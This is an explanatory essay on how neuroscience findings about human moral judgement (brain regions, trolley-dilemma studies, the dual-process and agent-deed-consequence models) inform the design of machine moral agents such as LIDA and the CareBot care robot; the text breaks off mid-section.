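# Building machine moral judgement on the neuroscience of human moral decisions

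## What brain science says about moral judgement and why machine designers use it

A moral judgement is an evaluation of an act, a person or an outcome as right or wrong, good or bad. Some researchers want machines to make such judgements in roughly the way the human brain does, with components that stand in for emotion, reward, empathy and the ability to infer what other people think. They draw on about three decades of neuroscience, in which experimenters have scanned people's brains during moral decisions, studied patients with brain damage, and altered brain activity with magnetic pulses and drugs.

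The more familiar method is to collect people's verdicts on a great many cases and train a model to predict them. This copies the output of human moral judgement, while brain-based design copies the process that produces it. Many different procedures give the same answers on any finite list of cases, so two machines built in these two ways could agree on every case in the training set and disagree on the next one. A designer who copies the process is betting that a machine that reaches its answers as people do will also judge new cases as people do.

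The goal is to build an artificial moral agent, a machine designed to take moral considerations into account in its own decisions. Such a machine can be simple. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2022) starts with a robot vacuum cleaner that has a ladybird in its path. She then discusses a care system for old people, which must decide how often to remind someone to take a medicine and when to call the family if the person has not moved for a while.

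Questions like these give designers one of their two main reasons for looking at the brain, which is that written rules cover too few situations. Nobody can list in advance every state a living room might be in. Misselhorn points to chess programs, whose programmers cannot foresee each move and so provide procedures for choosing moves. Paul Churchland, also a philosopher, goes further in the essay *Rules* and suggests that a fixation on rules may lead us to misdescribe what goes on inside people who behave well. If that is right, a rulebook would be the wrong thing to write even if it could cover every situation.

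Machine designers also use brain science because the brain is the only system known to make moral judgements across the whole range of ordinary life.

Neither reason alone makes a strong case for using brain science. The trouble with rules supports some kind of learning, but that could be training on people's verdicts. A working example of moral judgement may not be an example of good moral judgement, and whether human moral psychology is too disordered and biased to copy is a separate dispute.

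### The brain systems involved

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps bring emotion and value into decisions. Adults with damage there can usually give ordinary answers about what someone in a story ought to do. But they have trouble making their own choices, even in card games or about where to eat dinner. May, Workman and colleagues, in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, imagine a patient who knows that gory injuries are a rude topic at the table but cannot tell whether that rules out a very funny hiking story. In healthy people considering a rescue, activity in this region tracks the number of lives at stake combined with the chance of saving them.

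The amygdala, a pair of almond-shaped structures deeper in the brain, helps a person notice what matters in a scene, especially threats, and learn from it. People with psychopathy, who are typically callous and without remorse, show abnormal function in the amygdala and in its connections with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. By contrast, people who have given a kidney to a stranger tend to have larger amygdalae, which respond more to frightened faces.

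The striatum, also deep in the brain, helps people learn which actions bring rewards. It receives dopamine, a chemical messenger, from neurons in the midbrain. It is also involved in generosity and revenge. Its activity follows the value people put on giving to charity and on punishing a cheat.

The anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex also matter for empathy. The anterior insula helps track the state of one's own body, including pain and disgust. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. The recipient's insula becomes more active as the offer becomes more unfair. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, becomes active during pain, effort and conflict between responses. Both regions respond when a person watches somebody else get hurt, which is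 why they often appear in accounts of affective empathy, or coming to share another person's feeling.

The right temporoparietal junction lies above and behind the right ear. Its usual role is mentalising, which means working out what others believe, want and intend. Moral judgement needs this because an act can be wrong even when nobody is hurt. A failed poisoning, for example, is wrong only because of what the poisoner meant to do.

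Last comes the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, which people use to hold information in mind and to act on a rule against an impulse. Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton gave people repeated chances to win money by lying about whether they had predicted a coin flip. The consistently honest showed no extra activity in the control network that includes this region when they passed up the money. Those who cheated showed more of it, both when they lied and when they held back. (The same region has a leading part in the dual-process account, the theory that automatic emotional responses and controlled reasoning compete to produce moral judgements.)

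### No moral organ

Every region on that list also handles tasks that have nothing to do with morality. People use the striatum to learn where to find good coffee and the temporoparietal junction to guess what cards a poker player is holding. Early researchers hoped to find a part of the brain dedicated to morality but found none. Greene and Liane Young, two psychologists whose experiments shaped the field, compare morality with the category of vehicles. Bicycles, yachts and submarines share no common mechanism, and we group them by what they do. On their view, the "moral brain" is more or less the whole brain, applied to problems that we class as moral for reasons unrelated to neuroscience. The philosophers William Casebeer and Patricia Churchland also thought a moral module unlikely and expected moral thinking to involve many brain systems. May and colleagues reach the same conclusion from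 later evidence.

AI researchers already build general systems for learning values, predicting consequences and modelling other agents, so nobody has to invent a special moral component. But having these systems does not make a person or machine moral. Some people with psychopathic traits manipulate others skilfully, which takes a fair grasp of what those others believe and want. A designer who copies the general systems also has to copy whatever turns them to moral use, which is much harder to identify on a brain scan.

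### What each method can show

Most of the findings above about healthy brains come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Experimenters typically compare two conditions, such as reading about deliberate harm and reading about an accident, and look for regions where the signal differs. The result is a correlation, so a region may be active because the judgement depends on it or because it supports something else happening at the same time.

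Studies of brain damage come closer to showing cause. If patients lose an ability after losing a region, the damage was enough to impair the ability. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cautions that damage elsewhere might impair it just as well. Strokes and tumours also don't follow the borders of regions. According to *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, Siddiqi and colleagues scored the main brain-mapping methods for causal strength and gave natural lesions a moderate 4.5 out of 6.5. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in early life harms moral development far more than the same damage in an adult, so a region can be essential for acquiring an ability but less important for keeping it.

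Transcranial magnetic stimulation lets experimenters briefly disrupt activity in a brain region in healthy volunteers. When Young and colleagues applied it to the right temporoparietal junction, volunteers judged failed attempts at harm less harshly, giving more weight to the absence of injury. This is strong evidence because scanning had already implicated the same region in judgements about intention. However, the method works well only near the surface of the brain, so it cannot directly reach the amygdala or the striatum.

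Drugs can reach the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, which raises serotonin levels, and the volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. Experimenters using this method can choose which brain chemical to change but not where it acts, because serotonin affects both of these regions and others at once.

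### Reading a mental process off a scan

Much of the argument over the moral brain turns on a step that neuroscientists call reverse inference. The experimenter sees activity in a region, recalls that earlier studies found the region active during fear, and concludes that the volunteers felt fear. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, pointed out that this is not deductively valid, though it can carry some information. How much it carries follows from Bayes' theorem:

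P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

The last term weakens the inference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all tasks involve fear and a region is active in 80% of those tasks. If it is also active in 40% of the tasks that do not involve fear, seeing it active raises the probability of fear from 50% to about 67%. If it is active in only 10% of those other tasks, the probability rises to about 89%. The inference is therefore stronger when a region is selective, meaning that it is rarely active without the process, but the regions in the moral brain are not very selective.

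In 2011 Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to *The New York Times* to object to an article that had treated insula activity as a sign that people love their iPhones. They noted that several processes can activate the insula, and that in studies of decision making its activity accompanies negative emotions more often than positive ones. Specialists made the same mistake for years when they took activity in the anterior cingulate as a sign of mental conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts how others then showed that effort without any conflict activates the same area.

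When Greene and colleagues first scanned people thinking about sacrificial dilemmas (test cases in which harming one person would save several), they found extra activity in several brain regions for harms done up close, and took it as a sign of emotion. Those regions are now called the default mode network. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, cite evidence that activity there tracks how much detail a person is holding in mind, not the emotional tone of the experience. The scans may therefore have shown more activity for up-close harms because pushing a man off a bridge is easier to picture than pulling a lever.

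Quinlan and Cohen are willing to call the brain evidence for the dual-process account invalid, but that seems too strong for the field as a whole. In reply to the general worry, May and colleagues argue that a scan can still favour one theory over another if the two predict different activity, and that tests using lesions, stimulation and drugs do not depend on reverse inference in the same way. It is sensible to trust a claim about a region more when several methods agree, as they do for the right temporoparietal junction and intention, and to treat a role inferred from scanning alone as a hypothesis.

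Sample size is a separate problem. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, put the median neuroimaging sample at about 25 people. That can be enough to compare two conditions within the same brains, where effects are larger, but it is far too few for most attempts to link differences between people's brains to differences in their thinking or behaviour. WashU's *For accuracy, brain studies of complex behavior require thousands of people*, the university's own account of the work, gives the median reproducible correlation as 0.01, whereas published papers routinely report 0.2 or more. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that methods combining signals from many brain regions can work with fewer people. Still, findings that a brain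 region is larger or more active in altruists, including the kidney donors, deserve less confidence than a difference between two conditions in the same volunteers.

### What a designer can copy

Reinforcement learning is one part of the science that does not depend on a map of brain regions. It means learning by trial which actions bring the most reward over time, and it is both a branch of computer science and a theory of animal behaviour. May and colleagues use a cup of coffee to explain the difference between reward and value. Drinking it is rewarding. Grinding the beans is a chore, but it has value because it leads to the drinking. A learner can work out such values from the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If a child shares a toy and gets more praise than expected, the error is positive and the value of sharing goes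 up. If the child is scolded, the error is negative and the value falls. If the outcome is just as expected, the value stays the same. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed that the firing of some dopamine neurons closely matches the error signal in one reinforcement learning algorithm.

So a designer can copy the learning rule. The evidence for it includes recordings from single neurons, which are stronger evidence than most brain imaging. But the rule doesn't define what counts as a reward, so a machine could use it to learn cruel behaviour as efficiently as kind behaviour.

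A more ambitious approach is to copy the layout of brain regions, with one software module for each region and the modules connected as the regions are. This approach depends most on claims about what each region does, so a mistaken reverse inference gives a module the wrong function. A conflict detector labelled "anterior cingulate" may be useful, but its designer can't cite the brain in its support if the real region mostly tracks effort.

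Others would copy the innate drives, which determine part of what people find rewarding. These might include homeostasis, keeping internal states such as energy or temperature within the range needed to survive, or an inborn discomfort at another's distress. But nobody has a full list of these drives. May and colleagues place inborn responses mainly in the brain stem and in deep structures such as the amygdala and hypothalamus, whereas the moral network found by brain scans lies mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes.

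Finally, a designer can train a model to match brain scans of people making moral judgements. This doesn't require a theory of what a brain region such as the insula does. But the model may also learn to match unrelated parts of the signal, such as how vivid the story was or how hard it was to read. Of the four approaches, this is the closest to ordinary training on verdicts, because both fit a model to data from people. The difference is that the scans are recorded slightly earlier, before the person answers.

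## The dual-process account of emotion and calculation in moral dilemmas

The dual-process account looks more like a plan for a machine than any other theory from this research. It began with two thought experiments from philosophy. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to hit a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people approve of hitting the switch. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people disapprove of pushing him, although this would also kill one person to save five.

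It is surprisingly hard to find a principle that justifies both answers. Most people still approve of turning the trolley when the side track loops back to the main one, so that the trolley would come round and kill the five if the body of the person on the side track did not stop it. Their approval conflicts with one possible principle, that pushing the stranger is worse because it uses him as a means, whereas the person on the ordinary side track just happens to be in the way. Turning the trolley onto the loop also uses someone as a means.

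Greene offered a psychological explanation instead of a principle. The thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong automatic emotional response, which usually outweighs the argument that more people would be saved. The thought of hitting a switch sets off a weaker response, so people usually accept the argument. Psychologists call approval of the sacrifice a utilitarian judgement, after utilitarianism, the view that we should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall. They call disapproval a deontological judgement, after moral theories built on duties and rights.

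### The 2001 scans and the reaction times

Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, ran two experiments with nine undergraduates in each. Volunteers in a scanner read 60 dilemmas and judged whether a proposed action was appropriate. Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to go by bus or train. The researchers counted a moral dilemma as "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and did more than deflect an existing threat onto someone else. Stealing one patient's organs to save five others met this definition. The remaining moral dilemmas, such as whether to keep the money from a lost wallet, were classed as "impersonal".

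Personal dilemmas produced the extra activity that the researchers took as a sign of emotion, and less activity in some areas linked to working memory. Greene and Young later attributed the extra activity to imagining a scene rather than to emotion itself. Magnetic distortion also kept the researchers from imaging the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so the scans missed much of the region on which most of the argument later relied.

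The volunteers' reaction times looked like better evidence. If people who approve of pushing the stranger have to overcome a feeling, they should take longer to answer, just as people are slow to name the colour of green ink when it spells the word "red". In the second experiment, volunteers who approved did take longer, and only on the personal dilemmas.

The result did not hold up when McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data. Several "personal" dilemmas involved no real conflict, because there was no good reason for the harm. People rejected those actions very quickly, which lowered the average time for disapproval. In the dilemmas that did set lives saved against a repugnant act, approval and disapproval took equally long. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, conceded the point and said that Liane Young had already shown him the same flaw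 privately.

Greene kept the theory because by then he had a better experiment. In 2008 his group had people answer high-conflict dilemmas while a second task occupied their attention. The extra load slowed their approvals of sacrifice but not their refusals, as expected if only approvals depend on effortful reasoning. This did not explain why, without the load, approvals are no slower than refusals. Greene found that people who often approved of sacrifice were faster to approve than to refuse, while people who seldom approved were slower to approve. He suggested that some further process speeds up the frequent approvers. This was an ad hoc addition to the theory, and he left it to later research.

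### Patients who approve more often

Studies of people with brain damage might show that feelings cause the refusals, which scans cannot do. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 scenarios to six people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been damaged on both sides in adulthood. All six had weak bodily responses to emotional pictures. Interviews and family reports showed that five of them had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, while the sixth was less badly affected. For comparison, the researchers tested twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve with no brain damage.

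The patients answered like everyone else on the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. The 21 personal scenarios fell into two groups. In eight of them, the comparison volunteers were unanimous or nearly so, and the patients rejected the proposed act in all eight. One of these involved abandoning a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. In the remaining 13, a repugnant act would bring a real benefit, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people. Here the patients' odds of approving were 4.70 times those of the healthy volunteers and 5.38 times those of the other brain-damaged group, and the patients approved more often in all 13 scenarios.

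An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a ratio of rates. If a healthy person approves 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying those odds by 4.70 gives an approval rate of about 54%, whereas multiplying the rate itself would give 94%. Greene's 2009 description of the patients as making about five times more utilitarian judgements seems to reflect this mistake. The effect is still large, but there were only six patients, and the comparison with healthy volunteers only just reached statistical significance. Two other patient studies had found effects in the same direction.

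Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the explicit rules, including one against harming people and one in favour of saving as many as possible. On their account, the patients answered normally when the rules agreed, but had no feeling to hold them back from endorsing harm when the rules conflicted. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the patients so often followed the rule about saving the most people.

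People with this kind of damage also reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than others do, giving up money they could have kept. *The role of social cognition in decision making* therefore rejects any simple explanation based on altered emotional responsiveness. It also notes that players of the game win or lose real money, whereas nobody gains or loses anything by answering a trolley question. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens compassion and guilt but leaves anger badly controlled. If they are right, "emotion" is too coarse a label for a component in a machine. A designer who wants the normal pattern of refusals has to build something like concern for the victim, because a general capacity for strong reactions would not be enough.

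*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite effect in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region deep in the temporal lobe that supports memory and the imagining of scenes. These patients approved of sacrifice less often than other people and became more emotionally aroused during the task. One explanation is that they could not fully imagine the outcomes and relied on how the action felt. But Greene and Elinor Amit had earlier found that disrupting people's visual imagery makes them approve of sacrifice more often, presumably because they picture the victim less vividly. Both explanations could be true if picturing the victim and imagining the consequences are separable. A separate study of people with amnesia did not find the hippocampal effect.

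### How feelings and outcomes combine

The patients show that emotion matters but not how the brain settles a conflict between a feeling and a calculation. Shenhav and Greene (2014), in *Integrative Moral Judgment*, tried to separate the feeling, the calculation and the overall judgement. They scanned 39 people and analysed data from 35. Each person read 48 dilemmas in which saving the most lives meant actively harming someone, and after each one answered one of three questions: which option would produce better results, which they would feel worse about doing, or which was more morally acceptable. People did not know which question was coming until they had finished reading the dilemma.

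The researchers then predicted each person's moral ratings of the sacrifice from other people's ratings of its results and its unpleasantness:

moral acceptability = constant + 0.60 × (better results) − 0.30 × (feels worse)

Both terms had a clear effect. On this scale, an action that felt one point worse needed results half a point better to offset it. This does not mean that outcomes count twice as much as feelings, because nearly everyone agreed that the sacrifice would produce better results, so those ratings varied mainly within the top of the scale. Across the 48 dilemmas, moral acceptability correlated slightly more strongly with ratings of how bad the act felt (−0.60) than with the results ratings (0.52).

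In the scans, amygdala activity was higher when people found the sacrifice more unpleasant or less acceptable. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active during the moral question than during either of the others. Activity in the two regions was most closely linked when people reported feelings and least when they compared results. Shenhav and Greene infer that the amygdala supplies a negative signal about the action, which the ventromedial prefrontal cortex weighs against the expected outcome. They propose that the negative signal needs this route to affect the verdict, whereas reasoning about outcomes can affect it by another route. That would explain why damage to the region makes people more likely to approve of the sacrifice, rather than just making their answers erratic. Some of the amygdala results were close to the threshold for significance, but in 2015 Hutcherson and colleagues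 reported similar findings, with separate appraisals of emotion and outcomes combined in the same part of the frontal lobes.

The response times in one experiment fit less well with the usual summary of the theory as fast emotion against slow reason. People took 4.1 seconds on average to say which option would produce better results, 4.5 seconds to say which was more acceptable and 5.1 seconds to say which felt worse. Reporting a feeling may well be slower than having it, but the experiment still provides no evidence that calculation is the slow part.

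### Whether approval shows concern for others

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2014) raised a different objection in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. Utilitarians are supposed to care equally about everyone, including distant strangers. A person who would push a man off a bridge to save five people on the track may be concerned for the five, or may just not mind pushing him.

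Four online studies had 194, 283, 190 and 232 American participants. In the first, people who approved of more sacrifices tended to score higher on callous and selfish traits (r = 0.29) and to be more tolerant of business misconduct such as padding an expense account (r = 0.25). In the second, those who approved of more sacrifices tended to say they would give slightly less of an imaginary $100 bonus to charity (r = −0.12), and to agree slightly more that an action is rational only if it serves one's own interest (r = 0.16).

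The other two studies compared verdicts on sacrifice with views that utilitarians hold, for example that rich people should help the poor abroad and that it is wrong to favour one's own country over people in greater need. The verdicts and views were essentially unrelated, with correlations of −0.03 and −0.04, and controlling for callous traits did not reveal a relationship.

Most of these effects are small. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variation between people, and one of −0.12 for about 1%. The third study did not find the link with callous traits. In the fourth, participants could give away up to a dollar of real money, and their donations were unrelated to anything else the researchers measured. So the evidence that approvers are selfish is rather weak. Kahane and colleagues set out to test the assumption that approval goes along with wider altruism, and the evidence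 for that is weaker still.

Greene and his allies replied that "utilitarian" describes the judgement, not the person making it, much as somebody can cook an Italian meal without being Italian. This is a fair defence of the brain theory, which needs only a process that compares costs and benefits. But it means they can't also claim that approving of sacrifice shows unusual benevolence.

In 2018 Conway, Greene and others made a stronger reply using a method called process dissociation. It adds a matching set of dilemmas in which the harm does not bring a better result. Let U be the probability that a person decides by outcomes, and D the probability that, if outcomes don't settle it, the person refuses out of aversion to harm. Then:

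P(refuse when the harm is pointless) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(refuse when the harm saves more lives) = (1 − U) × D

U is the difference between the two refusal rates, and D follows from the second line. For example, suppose two hypothetical people, Ann and Bob, both refuse 60% of the useful sacrifices. Ann refuses 90% of the pointless ones, which gives U = 0.30 and D = 0.86. Bob refuses 65%, which gives U = 0.05 and D = 0.63. They get the same score on ordinary trolley questions, yet Ann is both more responsive to outcomes and more averse to harm.

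When Conway and colleagues repeated Kahane's studies with these measures, approval of sacrifice reflected both less concern about causing harm and more concern for the greater good. They also found that professional philosophers' verdicts on such cases differ according to whether they judge acts by their consequences. Both sides were therefore partly right, and the ordinary score mixes low concern about harm with high concern for the greater good. Trolley tests for machines should also include pointless harms, since otherwise a machine with no aversion to harm could pass for one that gives weight to saving lives.

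### A machine built on the account

The dual-process account would have a designer build an alarm and a calculator. The alarm learns from examples or bad experiences that certain kinds of action, such as striking or pushing people, are to be avoided, and it responds to the kind of action without working out what would follow. The calculator predicts what each option would lead to and adds up the harms and benefits, weighted by their probabilities. (Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett have each tied this split to a more general one between habit-based and planning-based values.)

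It is sensible engineering to give a machine both an emotion-like alarm and the ability to calculate consequences. If its model of the world is faulty, the machine might wrongly predict that pushing a stranger into the trolley's path would stop the trolley, and an alarm would at least make it pause. But an alarm alone would also be triggered by a surgeon's first cut, because it wouldn't take into account the benefit of the operation.

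The machine then needs a rule for cases in which emotion and calculation disagree, and the brain evidence does not provide one. Shenhav and Greene's weights of 0.60 and 0.30 describe 35 people with an average age of about 23, who differed among themselves. Lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, has the opposite effect to citalopram and makes people more willing to approve of sacrifice. A scanner might record both changes without showing which balance is right. Locating where the brain combines the signals does not help either, since a region can combine them in any proportion. Greene's 2001 paper calls its conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive". He has since argued, in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), that moral psychology favours judging acts by their consequences, but that is a philosophical argument about what to do with the brain findings.

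A recent test for artificial agents shows how much depends on the missing rule. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built 98 small trolley-style worlds for agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one of them the agent can do nothing and let five people die, flip a switch so that three die, or push a bystander so that only the bystander dies. The designer supplies two norms, one against causing harm in person and one against deaths in general, and ranks them. With the settings in their worked example, the higher norm gets a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. The score for deaths is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five, and the score for personal harm is 0 for pushing and 1 otherwise. Their formula then gives these totals:

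| Option | Deaths | Total if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Total if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the order changes pushing from by far the worst option to the best. Under the first ranking, two extra deaths make a difference of only 0.002. Rosen and colleagues cite the psychology of aversion to direct harm to justify including the personal norm, but they leave the ranking to whoever sets up the test. They also tried existing methods for training agents under safety constraints and found important limitations. Better training might fix those limitations, but it would not determine which ranking to use.

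### Agent, deed and consequence

Trolley problems leave out who is acting and why, which people normally care about a great deal. Veljko Dubljević, a neuroethics researcher at North Carolina State University, thinks this makes them a poor guide for self-driving cars. He gives the example of a self-driving car that must hit either a pedestrian or another car with five people in it. Counting lives favours hitting the pedestrian. But if the five are terrorists who know how the self-driving car's software works and are using it to kill the pedestrian, he told his university's news service, you might want it to hit the five.

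Dubljević's alternative is the agent-deed-consequence model, a theory of intuitive moral judgement, meaning the snap decision that something is right or wrong. In this model, people evaluate the agent's character or intentions, the deed and its consequences, each as positive or negative, and combine the results. He and a colleague proposed the model in 2014 and published the first experimental test in 2018, according to North Carolina State University's *Study Offers Insight Into How People Judge Good From Bad* (2018). His proposal for self-driving cars, *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), gives the example of a bad deed that people judge less severely because the agent meant well and things turned out well.

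Unlike the dual-process account, the model treats the reaction to consequences as another intuition rather than the product of slow reasoning. It also includes intentions, which fits the evidence on the right temporoparietal junction. The dual-process account does not obviously explain how people judge a failed poisoning, where someone intends harm but nobody is hurt.

A passenger might ask a self-driving car to go through a red light at an empty junction late at night. The simplest way to combine the three evaluations is a weighted average. The numbers below are invented for illustration and range from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

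| Passenger | Agent | Deed | Consequence | Verdict with equal weights | Verdict with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is badly hurt and needs a hospital | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.23 | −0.10 |
| Is late for a party | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.27 | −0.40 |
| Is faking an injury for fun | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.54 |

With equal weights, the car would go through the light for the injured passenger and refuse the others. This seems about right, and a rule based only on the deed could not distinguish these cases. But if the car gives more weight to the deed, it leaves the injured passenger waiting at the light. So the model, like the dual-process account, needs a rule for combining its parts, because knowing that people use three kinds of information does not settle how much each should count.

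The car also cannot detect intentions, so it cannot tell an injured passenger from one who is faking. If the injury is real with probability *p*, and the agent, deed and consequence scores have equal weight, then averaging the two rows gives an agent score of 1.7*p* − 0.9 and a consequence score of 0.5*p*. The deed score stays at −0.6, so the total is positive only when *p* is above about 0.68. A car following this rule would refuse a passenger if it put the probability of a real injury at 60%. Many people would find that heartless, given that the junction is empty. Once passengers learn what the car responds to, some will fake injuries more convincingly, which is the kind of exploitation that worried Dubljević.

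Recent work on the model has moved from crashes to ordinary driving. In *Morality on the road* (2025), Michael Pflanzer, Dubljević and colleagues gave professional philosophers written scenarios about low-stakes traffic decisions. Dubljević told AlphaGalileo, a science news service, that training self-driving cars to make moral decisions requires measurable data, and that the team chose philosophers because they would be the most detail-oriented critics of its data collection method. In another 2025 paper, Cecchini and Dubljević used the model to classify the kinds of decisions that automated driving systems face.

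The survey tests a way to gather training data, so it doesn't show whether a car could judge a stranger's intentions in traffic. It also brings the model close to the familiar method of training on people's verdicts. The brain-inspired theory adds a way of varying the stories so that the data show how a verdict changes when only the driver's motive changes, which a list of overall verdicts could easily hide. But a car trained on the answers would still learn how to weigh motive, deed and outcome from the people surveyed.

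## LIDA and a simulated prefrontal cortex, two early designs

To make a moral decision, a machine has to notice that something in front of it matters morally, recall what bears on it, weigh what to do, and stop thinking in time to act. LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent), a computer model of the human mind developed by Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, covers this whole sequence. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) works out how LIDA could handle moral decisions. Four years later Alessio Plebe, a cognitive scientist at the University of Messina, built a small network and trained it not to steal apples. LIDA is based on a theory of how attention works, whereas Plebe's network simulates brain regions and the connections between them.

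### Rules from above, dispositions from below

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had already divided approaches to building a moral machine into top-down and bottom-up. A top-down designer starts with an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, or a set of rules, such as the Ten Commandments, and works out what a computer would need to apply it. A bottom-up designer lets the machine acquire its behaviour through learning or simulated evolution, and uses ethical theory, if at all, only to describe the desired behaviour.

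Top-down and bottom-up approaches both have problems. A machine that applied utilitarianism would need to know a great deal about human psychology and the effects of its actions, and would still have to judge whether it had enough information to begin. Bottom-up dispositions can be bad. Wallach and colleagues give the example of prejudice, which can form when an agent comes to associate negative feelings with anyone outside its own group. They therefore want a hybrid in which top-down principles correct bottom-up dispositions, and they offer LIDA as a way for the two to interact.

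### A contest for attention

LIDA is based on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run at the same time, mostly outside awareness. Some of them form coalitions, which compete for attention. The winning coalition occupies the global workspace, which broadcasts the coalition's contents to all the other processes. These contents are what the person is conscious of at that moment, and the broadcast recruits other processes to help choose an action. Franklin's group uses "conscious" only in this functional sense and does not claim that LIDA has experiences.

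LIDA repeats a cycle of perceiving, attending and acting. According to the model, each cycle takes roughly 300 milliseconds in humans, but the cycles overlap, so five to ten occur every second. Wallach and colleagues cite several neuroscience studies that fit this timing, but acknowledge that none of them is conclusive.

In *Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture*, Madl and Franklin (2015) used LIDA to control CareBot, a simulated care robot. CareBot operates in a simple two-dimensional world with patients, a kitchen and a power outlet. In their main example, CareBot has just brought food to one patient when another calls out.

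CareBot first uses simple detectors to check what it sees and hears. These activate nodes in its perceptual memory that represent the patients, the call, the food and the battery level. The nodes with enough activation enter a working memory, together with any related facts from long-term memory, such as which medicines a patient needs.

Small programs called codelets then search working memory, each for its own kind of content, and assemble what they find into coalitions. One coalition contains the patient beside the robot and the goal of delivering the food. Another contains the call and the patient who made it. LIDA broadcasts the contents of the coalition with the most activation.

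CareBot's procedural memory holds templates, each with a situation, an action and an expected result. Templates that match the broadcast gain activation, and CareBot carries out the action from one of them, in this case handing over the food. If the call is a medical emergency, a special detector gives the call much more activation, and CareBot goes to the caller instead.

### How feelings give options their weight

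Feelings are also nodes in LIDA's perceptual memory. Each is always positive or always negative, and its activation represents the feeling's current strength. A feeling can help a coalition compete for attention. If the feeling is part of the broadcast, it adds activation to any action template that includes it. Madl and Franklin suggest a "concern" node for CareBot, which would respond to cries for help and to quick, uncontrolled downward movement. Strong concern would lead the robot to call the emergency services.

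Wallach and colleagues give LIDA no other source of motivation. A machine built on the dual-process account would have one system for emotional alarm and another for calculating consequences, and its designer would need a rule for settling disputes between them. LIDA needs no such rule because its feelings and its thoughts about consequences compete in the same process. But someone still has to decide how much activation a cry for help should get compared with an undelivered meal.

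Madl and Franklin describe CareBot's concern node as bottom-up. It affects the robot's choice without any explicit rule, but the robot does not learn it from experience. Instead, the designers would choose the detectors and their weights by hand to produce the right level of concern. Wallach and colleagues also question whether a number representing a feeling can do everything that a bodily feeling does.

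Madl and Franklin also imagine a diabetic patient who asks CareBot for a very sugary dessert. The sugar could activate the concern node, and the robot would contact a human caregiver instead of handing over the dessert. If it could not reach anyone, it would have to weigh the patient's right to choose against their health, which takes LIDA more than one cycle.

### Deliberation and the place of rules

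LIDA's method of deliberation comes from William James, who in 1890 described voluntary action as a kind of inner debate. One idea proposes an action, others object to it or support it, and the person acts once the objections stop. In LIDA, codelets do the proposing, objecting and supporting.

Wallach and colleagues give the example of an employee who is tempted to copy the company's licensed Photoshop software onto a home computer. A proposer codelet brings this idea into the global workspace. This starts a timer and puts the proposal in working memory, where it calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal", because the agent already associates copying with stealing. An objector codelet forms a coalition around the thought that copying would be stealing. If this coalition wins the contest for attention, the timer stops and resets. A supporter codelet may then bring up the thought that the software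 would be used for work, which restarts the timer. Once the timer runs out without another objection, the agent copies the software, unless an emergency intervenes.

This debate could go on forever, so LIDA has ways to end it. Proposals, objections and supporting arguments all lose some activation each time they reach the workspace. The timer also runs for a little less time after each restart.

Suppose, for illustration, that the timer starts at two seconds, each restart shortens it by 20%, and there are five broadcasts a second. After eleven restarts the timer lasts about 0.17 seconds, which is less than the 0.2 seconds between broadcasts, so it can run out before another objection has a chance to appear.

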